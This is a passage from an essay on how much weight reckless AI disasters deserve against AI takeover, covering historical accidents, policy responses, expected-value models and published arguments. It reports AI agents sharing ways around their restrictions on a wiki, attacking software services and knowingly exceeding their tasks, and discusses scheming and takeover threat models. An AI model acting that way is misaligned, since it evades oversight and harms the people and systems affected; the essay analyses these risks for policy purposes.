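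A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Its design had two serious flaws. The nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, and the control rods could briefly increase the power as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen signs of these problems in an accident near Leningrad in 1975 and in tests in Lithuania in 1983, but the authorities did not fix them in time.

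After the Chernobyl explosion, engineers altered the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of this type and made emergency shutdown faster. Governments agreed on a treaty that required them to notify one another quickly of accidents that might affect other countries. But the last of Chernobyl's other reactors ran until 2000, and Russia still operates several of the same type. In Italy, by contrast, voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its plants.

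Both accidents led to real improvements, mostly in preventing similar accidents. They did not prepare Japan for the 2011 tsunami, which flooded the backup generators at Fukushima and led to three meltdowns. Beckstead expected lessons to be narrow in this way. He noted that people often cite the 1918 flu when arguing for better protection from pandemics, but that the flu did much less to make them prepare for nuclear weapons.

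Conditions after the nuclear accidents also favoured learning, because investigators had records, working laboratories and governments that could enforce new rules. Survivors of a global collapse might have none of these. They might know that AI caused the collapse but not which mistake to avoid.

Even today, AI developers cannot investigate failures as thoroughly as engineers in older fields. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with NASA's engineers after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Those engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the fire's probable causes and redesign it, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes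 rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

### The response to the AI incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments and companies a chance to learn from a failure that had done little damage. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives a timeline of the responses. A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In August OpenAI said its largest planned training run was on hold. More than 100 companies called for collective action against AI-driven cyberattacks but made no binding commitments.

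Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. Representative Greg Casar, who led the group, called the company's answers insufficient. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

The most prominent response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no deadlines. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

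*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

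Congress could impose binding rules but had not done so by early December. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In December the publication Transformer counted three other major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even without a new law, a court could order OpenAI to pay or to change its practices. But a judgment would directly bind only OpenAI, and other companies would have to guess what it meant for them.

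So far, the responses consist of promises, investigations, proposals and an undecided lawsuit, and none has given AI companies a new legal duty. The comparison with Three Mile Island is a little unfair, because only five months have passed and the July attack caused no damage comparable to a meltdown. But the NRC already had the power to license reactors and set conditions for them when the accident happened, whereas Congress would first have to create a comparable regulator for AI.

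The July break-in also meets only one of the conditions that *AI Survival Stories* gives for an accident to produce a ban. AI agents clearly caused it, but it was small, and isolating the test better might have prevented it. A weak response to such an incident is therefore limited evidence about how people would respond to a disaster that killed millions.

People also cannot learn from failures they do not hear about. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Much the same behaviour preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of the wiki edits only in September, when independent researchers published the evidence. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the July break-in.

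### Whether lessons carry over to the decisive case

People might learn how to prevent reckless accidents and still fail when they build an AI that can take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2026 and suggested calling the difficulty the "Irretrievability Problem". He accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but argues that they may not learn enough, because they can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the decisive test comes with a system strong enough to do so. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

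His examples come from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its $813 million *Mars Observer* in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked and collected in its pipes over 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics, but tests on Earth could not fully reproduce the journey. France applied the lessons of the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its borders. But in 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, faster than the French had thought possible, and France did not get another chance to prepare.

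One of his examples also bears on political correction. In 1982 engineers sent the *Viking 1* lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a fix. A rebuilt society could make a similar error if it abolished free elections or a free press during an emergency, because it would need them to discover and reverse its other mistakes.

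Readers have compared Yudkowsky's argument with older replies to him. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had accused him of confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn anything beforehand, and expected experiments to teach people a lot about alignment. Another researcher, Sam Marks, had argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give people several chances to respond. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that people can learn from non-existential failures.

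Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this, and that the dispute is over whether people will learn enough. They seem right about what is in dispute. Neither side can settle it with historical examples. The Maginot Line shows only that lessons can fail to carry over, and Germany also had only one chance in 1940 but its plan worked.

Another reader thought the argument depends on the kind of failure. A failed attempt to align a scheming AI that wants power could be final, but an AI that cheats on its tasks without wanting power might leave people able to try again. This recovery argument applies to the reckless AI itself, but a world that recovered from a disaster caused by such an AI might later build a scheming one. Better-isolated tests and more reliable shutdown procedures might not be enough to control it.

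One success would not be enough either, because people would keep building new systems. If each new system had a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving 100 of them would be only about 37 per cent. If the risk started at 10 per cent but halved with each system, the chance of surviving them all would stay above 80 per cent, however many systems people built. A rebuilt world would therefore have to keep reducing the risk to correct its course, and a single round of reforms after the disaster would not achieve this.

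### Whether it is better to fail early

If people learn mainly from accidents, preventing the early ones might be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures can do harm under certain assumptions. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, so she would fall further and perhaps die, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

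1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They do not apply the reasoning to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make them more dangerous later.

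The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose the number of deaths in a first failure doubles with each year of AI progress, and a safety measure delays that failure by three years. The failure would then kill eight times as many people. If the measure might also prevent the failure altogether, it would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of prevention exceeded 87.5 per cent. The argument fails if safety research could achieve this, or if the danger grows much more slowly.

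The paper considers three groups of replies. "Optimists" reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The paper answers that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. "Mitigators" reject the second premise and would limit the damage from a failure, as cushions under the climber would. The paper replies that mitigation faces the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. It concedes that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, as handles fixed to the rock would both prevent a fall and soften it.

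"Holists" object that the argument covers only the first failure, not what follows. One version of the objection is that people would learn more from a larger first failure, so delaying it could have benefits. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make each climb worse, they make a series of climbs worse too. They think it naive to expect one large failure to end all climbing, but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. Another version compares AI failures to the attacks of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the town becomes the first target and the first attack is larger, but lives are still saved.

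The holists' objection seems the most damaging because the climbing analogy fails here. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but developers whose AI causes an accident still have the AI and can keep improving it. If they carry on as before, an early accident harms people without preventing the later disaster. Failing early helps only if people respond by stopping or changing course, which is what the correction link requires.

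*AI Survival Stories* describes a case where a disaster could have led people to correct course. In 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody sees a reason to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger AI destroys humanity. If the city's destruction would have led to an effective worldwide ban, then saving the city led to everyone's death. But nobody in 2030 could know that, and the city's destruction might instead have led to a short pause, a war, or a ban on the wrong thing. The paper recommends planning in advance how to turn any accident or near miss into limits on dangerous research, but it does not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

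*Will there be warning shots?* gives two examples of why such plans matter. After COVID-19, governments did little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. An AI disaster could likewise strengthen whichever plan powerful people already had, including a plan to build more capable AI as a defence. Survivors of a collapse might have neither the time nor the experts to draw up a better plan, so the plans most likely to help them are those that people write and store on paper beforehand.

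## How much weight these disasters should get against AI takeover

A government preparing for AI disasters has to decide how much to spend on reckless ones and how much on preventing a takeover. Reckless disasters may well be more common, but humanity would probably recover from most of them. How much that should reduce their weight depends partly on the odds of recovery and partly on how much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one, an ethical question on which people disagree.

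### A formula and an invented example

Two numbers can stand for the four links of recovery. Let *r* now be the chance that a disaster is permanent because the harm never stops, too few people survive, or the survivors never rebuild. Let *u* be the change in the risk of a later existential catastrophe if humanity does recover, compared with a world in which the disaster never happened. The existential risk that the disaster adds is then

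P(disaster) × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*].

The second number covers the correction link, and it is negative if people learn enough from the disaster.

The figures in this example are invented. A takeover has a 5 per cent chance of happening and is permanent in 90 per cent of cases, so it contributes 4.5 per cent. A reckless-agent disaster has a 10 per cent chance, but with *r* at 1 per cent and *u* at zero, it contributes only 0.1 per cent. Takeover then deserves 45 times as much weight, even though the disaster is twice as likely.

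If the recovered world faces a later risk 5 percentage points higher than before, the disaster adds about 0.6 per cent and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. If the later risk is 5 points lower, the total is about −0.4 per cent, so the disaster counts as a gain on this measure. The table gives the ratio of takeover to disaster for other values.

| | *u* = −5 points | *u* = 0 | *u* = +5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
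| *r* = 1% | disaster lowers total risk | 45 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| *r* = 5% | 180 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| *r* = 20% | 2.8 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| *r* = 45% | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

With *u* at zero, the two dangers deserve equal weight only if *r* is 45 per cent, meaning that nearly half of all reckless disasters are permanent. That seems far too high. But an *r* of 1 per cent is also a strong assumption, because it requires each of the first three links to hold with a probability of about 99.7 per cent. If each holds with a probability of 95 per cent, *r* is about 14 per cent and takeover deserves only about three times as much weight as reckless disasters.

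*r* is also an average over very different disasters. Suppose 99 of every 100 are events such as blackouts and hacks, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being permanent. The other releases something like mirror bacteria and has a 90 per cent chance of being permanent. The average is still about 1 per cent, but nine-tenths of it comes from that single disaster. Someone who accepted the 45-to-1 ratio could ignore most reckless disasters, at least as existential risks, and concentrate on the few that might be permanent.

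The formula slightly overstates the permanent losses, because a world that avoided the disaster might have been lost later anyway. If the chance of that later loss is one in six, the permanent part of each total shrinks by a sixth. The 45-to-1 ratio stays the same, and the 8-to-1 ratio becomes about 6.5 to 1.

### How much estimates of permanence differ

The closest published figures for *r* concern nuclear war. Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent over a century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley use both figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. Together, the figures imply that about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would be existential.

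Other estimates are much higher. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, surveyed researchers on global catastrophes and asked how much a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The average answer was 42 per cent, while Sandberg himself used a range that averaged about 7 per cent.

If a reckless disaster did this much damage to the future, the invented example would give a ratio of about 22 to 1 using Ord's figures, 6 to 1 using Sandberg's and nearly 1 to 1 using the survey's. People who have thought about the same catastrophe therefore disagree enough to change the answer from mostly ignoring reckless disasters to treating them like takeover.

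The figures are not quite comparable. Ord's covers only the catastrophe that the war itself would cause, and he counts its effect on other risks separately. The survey covered every route to a worse future, so its answer corresponds to the whole bracket in the formula, including *u*. The survey is also weak evidence, because only 8 of the 32 researchers replied. Four of those replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and promotes the foods that the paper evaluates. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the answers towards greater harm from nuclear war. Since most reckless disasters would be milder than a full-scale nuclear war, even an accurate figure for the war would be too high for the average disaster.

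### Counting only people now alive

Another measure counts only expected deaths among people alive today. Suppose the reckless disaster in the example kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. A 10 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is 80 million expected deaths. A 5 per cent chance of a takeover that kills everyone is 400 million expected deaths. The ratio is now 5 to 1 instead of 45 to 1.

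The 400 million is an upper bound, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. If takeovers killed half of humanity on average, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1. The largest nuclear famine that Xia and colleagues modelled could kill more than 5 billion people, and a 10 per cent chance of that would mean over 500 million expected deaths, more than from takeover. Counting expected deaths also removes the odd result for negative *u*, since no lesson for later generations can offset the deaths.

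Shulman and Thornley show how much governments should do on this basis alone. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10 per cent), nuclear war (5 per cent) and engineered pandemics (3 per cent) to get a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

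They then estimate that ten years of measures to reduce the risk, such as better laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens, changes to nuclear policy and research on AI safety, would cost the United States less than $400 billion. If the measures cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in many people's risk of death, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million per life saved. At that figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

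The weakest part of the argument is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and with a less cautious value of life and discount rate, they calculate benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

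In their comparison of nuclear war and AI, the weight each gets depends on whether the measure is expected deaths or existential risk. Ord's estimates make an AI catastrophe twice as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, so AI gets about twice the weight if both would kill similar numbers of people. But he puts existential risk at 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, which gives AI 100 times the weight. Reckless AI disasters resemble nuclear war in that they would kill many people but usually leave a chance of recovery.

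### How much the future should count

With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. The case for the existential measure rests on Parfit's view that those last 80 million deaths would make a greater difference than the first 7.92 billion, because they would end humanity's future.

Many people do not share this view at first, but they move towards it when they think about the future. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

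Bostrom drew a practical rule, "maxipok", from similar reasoning. People who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had earlier written that, for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Under maxipok, only *r* and *u* matter when comparing a reckless disaster with a takeover, so the number of deaths matters only if it changes one of them.

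Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which also gives great weight to the long-term future, argues that Bostrom's rule is too narrow. In its example, governments must decide whether to form a strong world government to stop bioterrorists. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and reduce the value of the whole future by 5 per cent. Bostrom's rule favours forming the world government. But if the best available future is worth 100, forming it has a value of 95, while refusing has an expected value of 99.

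A recovered world could have the same defect. Suppose a reckless disaster makes no later catastrophe more likely, but emergency rule leaves every later century 5 per cent worse. The formula with *u* at zero would miss this loss. Including it would subtract about 0.5 per cent of the future's expected value, on top of the 0.1 per cent from permanent collapse, and bring the ratio back to about 8 to 1.

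Bostrom could reply that such middling futures are rare. He has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might approach the best possible path over time, so the only question is whether humanity avoids catastrophe. Forethought offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. The counterexample is convincing, but it shows only that middling futures are possible. How likely they are depends on whether anyone can lock in values or institutions, which could happen this century, according to the essay.

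David Thorstad, a philosopher, has a different objection, which accepts Parfit's and Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks how much good it does to prevent a catastrophe this century if later centuries are just as dangerous. Let each century of human life have value *v*, and let *x* be the risk of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

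*v* × (1 − *x*)/*x*.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *x*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*x* (the century itself plus the expected future after it). The *x* cancels, so the gain is *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. In this model, a high risk is no more reason to care about reducing it than a low one, though people who think the danger is very high usually assume otherwise.

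If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but the increase is smaller than one might expect while the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, for example, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.01 per cent in each century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly die out later in the period. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. It makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but they would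 do better to enjoy the time left if it lasts for a year.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass. He argues that the hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail, and that even if all the world's countries united, reducing existential risk would become at most about 20 times as important to the largest of them. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that rich societies will eventually spend enough on safety to bring the risk close to zero, much as rich countries tend to clean up their pollution. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. He also objects that the model assumes societies spend their money optimally.

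However, he explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance if a single powerful system managed all the other risks. This omission matters a lot here, because avoiding a takeover now would be worth far more than his model implies if well-designed AI could make later centuries safe. The far future deserves less weight if no such AI is coming.

The two measures are ends of one scale. Suppose losing humanity's future is *F* times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. With the earlier figures and *u* at zero, takeover gets five times the weight of the reckless disaster when *F* is zero, about 16 times when *F* is 4, and about 41 times when *F* is 100. Thorstad's doubts therefore lower the ratio, but even someone who values the whole future at just four times the present generation should give takeover much more weight than they would by counting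 deaths alone.

The negative values of *u* remain a problem. If a disaster lowered later risk by 5 points, adding the two measures would still count it as a gain whenever *F* was above about 2.5. Anyone who finds that unacceptable could hold that nobody may sacrifice hundreds of millions of people to make later generations safer, whatever the totals. One could also doubt the estimate of *u*, since people might learn the same lessons from a near miss. Shulman and Thornley add that a democracy could not keep a policy that imposed extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk, because most citizens would stop supporting it.

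### If takeover is less likely than it seems

The ratio also depends on the chance of takeover, which is at least as uncertain as *r*. Carlsmith put the existential risk from power-seeking AI at more than 10 per cent by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the main reasons for expecting it are incomplete.

Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI reach many different goals, but the AI might still not pursue power, because it may have other goals that count against doing so. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An AI that pursued some power might also stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity. An argument that an AI would take over has to establish that it would go that far, and Thorstad thinks most of these arguments establish only that power is useful.

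One common argument is that developers reward an AI for something slightly different from what they want, so the AI learns the wrong goal. In one experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions better. He asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why.

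The other main argument is a mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states and earns a reward in each one. They proved that if one state leaves open at least as many options as another, it is the better choice for at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states. An agent that has been shut down has only one option left, so staying on is the better choice for most reshufflings.

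Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most reshufflings now favour going there. If a clever agent would see that counting sheep forever amounts to being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want. He adds that a person choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her is no more likely to do wrong just because many other crimes are also available.

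These are good objections to the arguments, but they do not show that takeover is unlikely, and Thorstad does not estimate its probability. His evidence from GPT-4o is particularly weak, because a model may act differently during a long task than its answer to a question suggests, and many of the agents at Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their tasks.

His doubts can still change the ratio. If, to use invented numbers again, they reduced the chance of takeover from 5 per cent to 2.5, with *r* at 1 per cent and *u* at zero, the ratio would fall from 45:1 to about 22:1. For the two dangers to get equal weight, the chance of takeover would have to fall to about 0.11 per cent, or to 1 per cent if we count only people now alive. So a fairly strong sceptic about power-seeking who cares mainly about the present generation should worry about both dangers equally, while a sceptic who cares about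 the far future should probably still put takeover first.

Some of the probability taken from takeover might move to reckless disasters, because an AI that does not want lasting power could still have faulty goals and great abilities. If all 2.5 points moved, the disaster would have a 12.5 per cent chance and the ratio would be 18 to 1. But the reasons for doubting takeover may apply to recklessness too. If capable models do weigh human welfare against their instructions, they should be less willing to black out a city to finish a job, as well as less willing to seize power.

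### Why Google DeepMind set mistakes aside

AI companies make similar judgements when they decide which dangers to work on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches at least the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the risks into four areas:

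- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm through a short series of outputs without realising that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

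Their plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes, such as an AI that runs a power grid overloading a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, which it has already made extremely unlikely to cause severe harm. They admit that this is partly because they set a very high bar for severe harm. They conclude that mistakes are much less likely to cause it than misuse or misalignment, and recommend four precautions: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and introducing it in stages.

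Much of this is reasonable, and like the recovery argument, it treats the lack of an adversary as the main source of safety. But DeepMind's work still covers some reckless agents. An agent that knows its developer would forbid an action and takes it anyway is misaligned by this definition, even if it does not seek power. Shah and colleagues would therefore count much of what happened at Hugging Face as misalignment, which they do work on. Their plan includes monitoring models and restricting their access, which would limit a reckless agent as well as a scheming one.

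The comparison with human mistakes is less reassuring when many copies of a model share a flaw. Testing would probably catch a frequent flaw but could easily miss one that appears only under rare conditions. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes in each task but encourage people to hand over more dangerous tasks.

Some of the worst routes to permanent harm are at least partly structural risks, which the paper leaves out because they often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. Whether an AI failure leads to war depends on governments, and if a society can't switch off its AI because hospitals need it, no single company caused the problem. A developer may reasonably leave these risks to others, but that makes sense for society only if someone else takes them on.

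### Where the next dollar should go

Even a firm ratio of 45 to 1 would not mean that takeover should get the next dollar. What matters for that decision is

(size of the risk) × (share of it that the extra dollar removes).

Suppose another $10 million would remove 1/5,000 of the takeover risk, because many people already work on it, but 1/50 of the neglected risk from reckless disasters. In the invented example, spending the money on preventing takeover would reduce existential risk by 0.0009 percentage points. Spending it on preventing reckless disasters would reduce existential risk by 0.002 points, more than twice as much, even though they are the smaller danger.

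People usually take the most effective steps first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent. If the risk from takeover is 45 times as large as the risk from reckless disasters, and the two are equally tractable, the best split would give takeover 45 times as much money. If takeover already had 100 times as much, the next dollar should go to reckless disasters.

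Denkenberger and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The study compared spending on these foods with spending on AI safety, using a computer model that drew each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times. One version used the survey described above, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The main averages for nuclear war were:

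| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full-scale US–Russian nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | about $80 million | about $40 million |
| Time for which preparation stays useful | 20 years | about 75 years |

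Both versions also covered smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10 per cent. For AI, the study used a roughly 5 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe over a century. It assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, that each would cost about $6 million over a career, and that doubling their work would prevent a further 3 per cent of the bad outcomes.

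In both versions of the model, a dollar did more good when spent on resilient foods than on AI safety. At the spending levels of the time, the next dollar for resilient foods did about 400 times as much for the long-term future as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version, and about 100 times as much in Sandberg's. By the hundred-millionth dollar, the advantage had fallen to about 6 times in the survey version and 4 times in Sandberg's. The probability that the hundred-millionth dollar still did more good than a dollar for AI safety was 84 per cent in the survey version and 93 per cent in Sandberg's.

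The paper says that AI is a bigger danger than nuclear winter. It attributes the advantage of resilient foods over AI safety largely to neglect, since people had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing these foods, whereas the value of AI safety was calculated as if its budget had already reached $3 billion. The advantage shrinks quickly because the first few million dollars would pay for the cheapest steps, such as making sure that governments know these foods exist.

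The exact ratios deserve little trust. They date from 2022, when AI was far less advanced, and depend on guesses about events that have never happened, made by people with an interest in the answer. Denkenberger and colleagues had to make three to five of the most important inputs pessimistic at once to reverse the result, but they warn that uncertainty outside the model greatly reduces their confidence. They also compared two ways of spending money rather than reckless AI and takeover, though resilient foods would help the survivors of any disaster that ruined harvests, including a war that began with an AI failure.

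The choice of measure affects how we rank projects as well as dangers. Refuges that could shelter a few thousand people and help them rebuild would save hardly anyone now alive, so they have almost no value if we count only present deaths. They look much better to someone who cares about the far future, because they directly improve humanity's chances of surviving and rebuilding. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund such refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. Even $5 a year from each American would raise about $1.65 billion.

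Projects can also overlap, so adding up their separate benefits may overstate their combined benefit. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first number and early detection would halve the second. Either project alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. Recovery measures overlap in the same way. Better shutdown procedures make stored food less valuable because fewer disasters would leave people needing it.

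Other projects reduce both dangers, so the ratio hardly matters for them. Limits on what an AI agent can access would hinder both reckless and power-seeking agents, and a donor could support them without deciding which danger is worse. Research on *r* may also be worth more than its direct effect on safety, because it could change where money should go. If a study of how survivors would grow food or restart a power grid raised the estimate from 1 per cent to 20, the ratio of takeover to reckless disasters would fall from 45:1 to about 2:1, and far more money than the study cost should then be reallocated.
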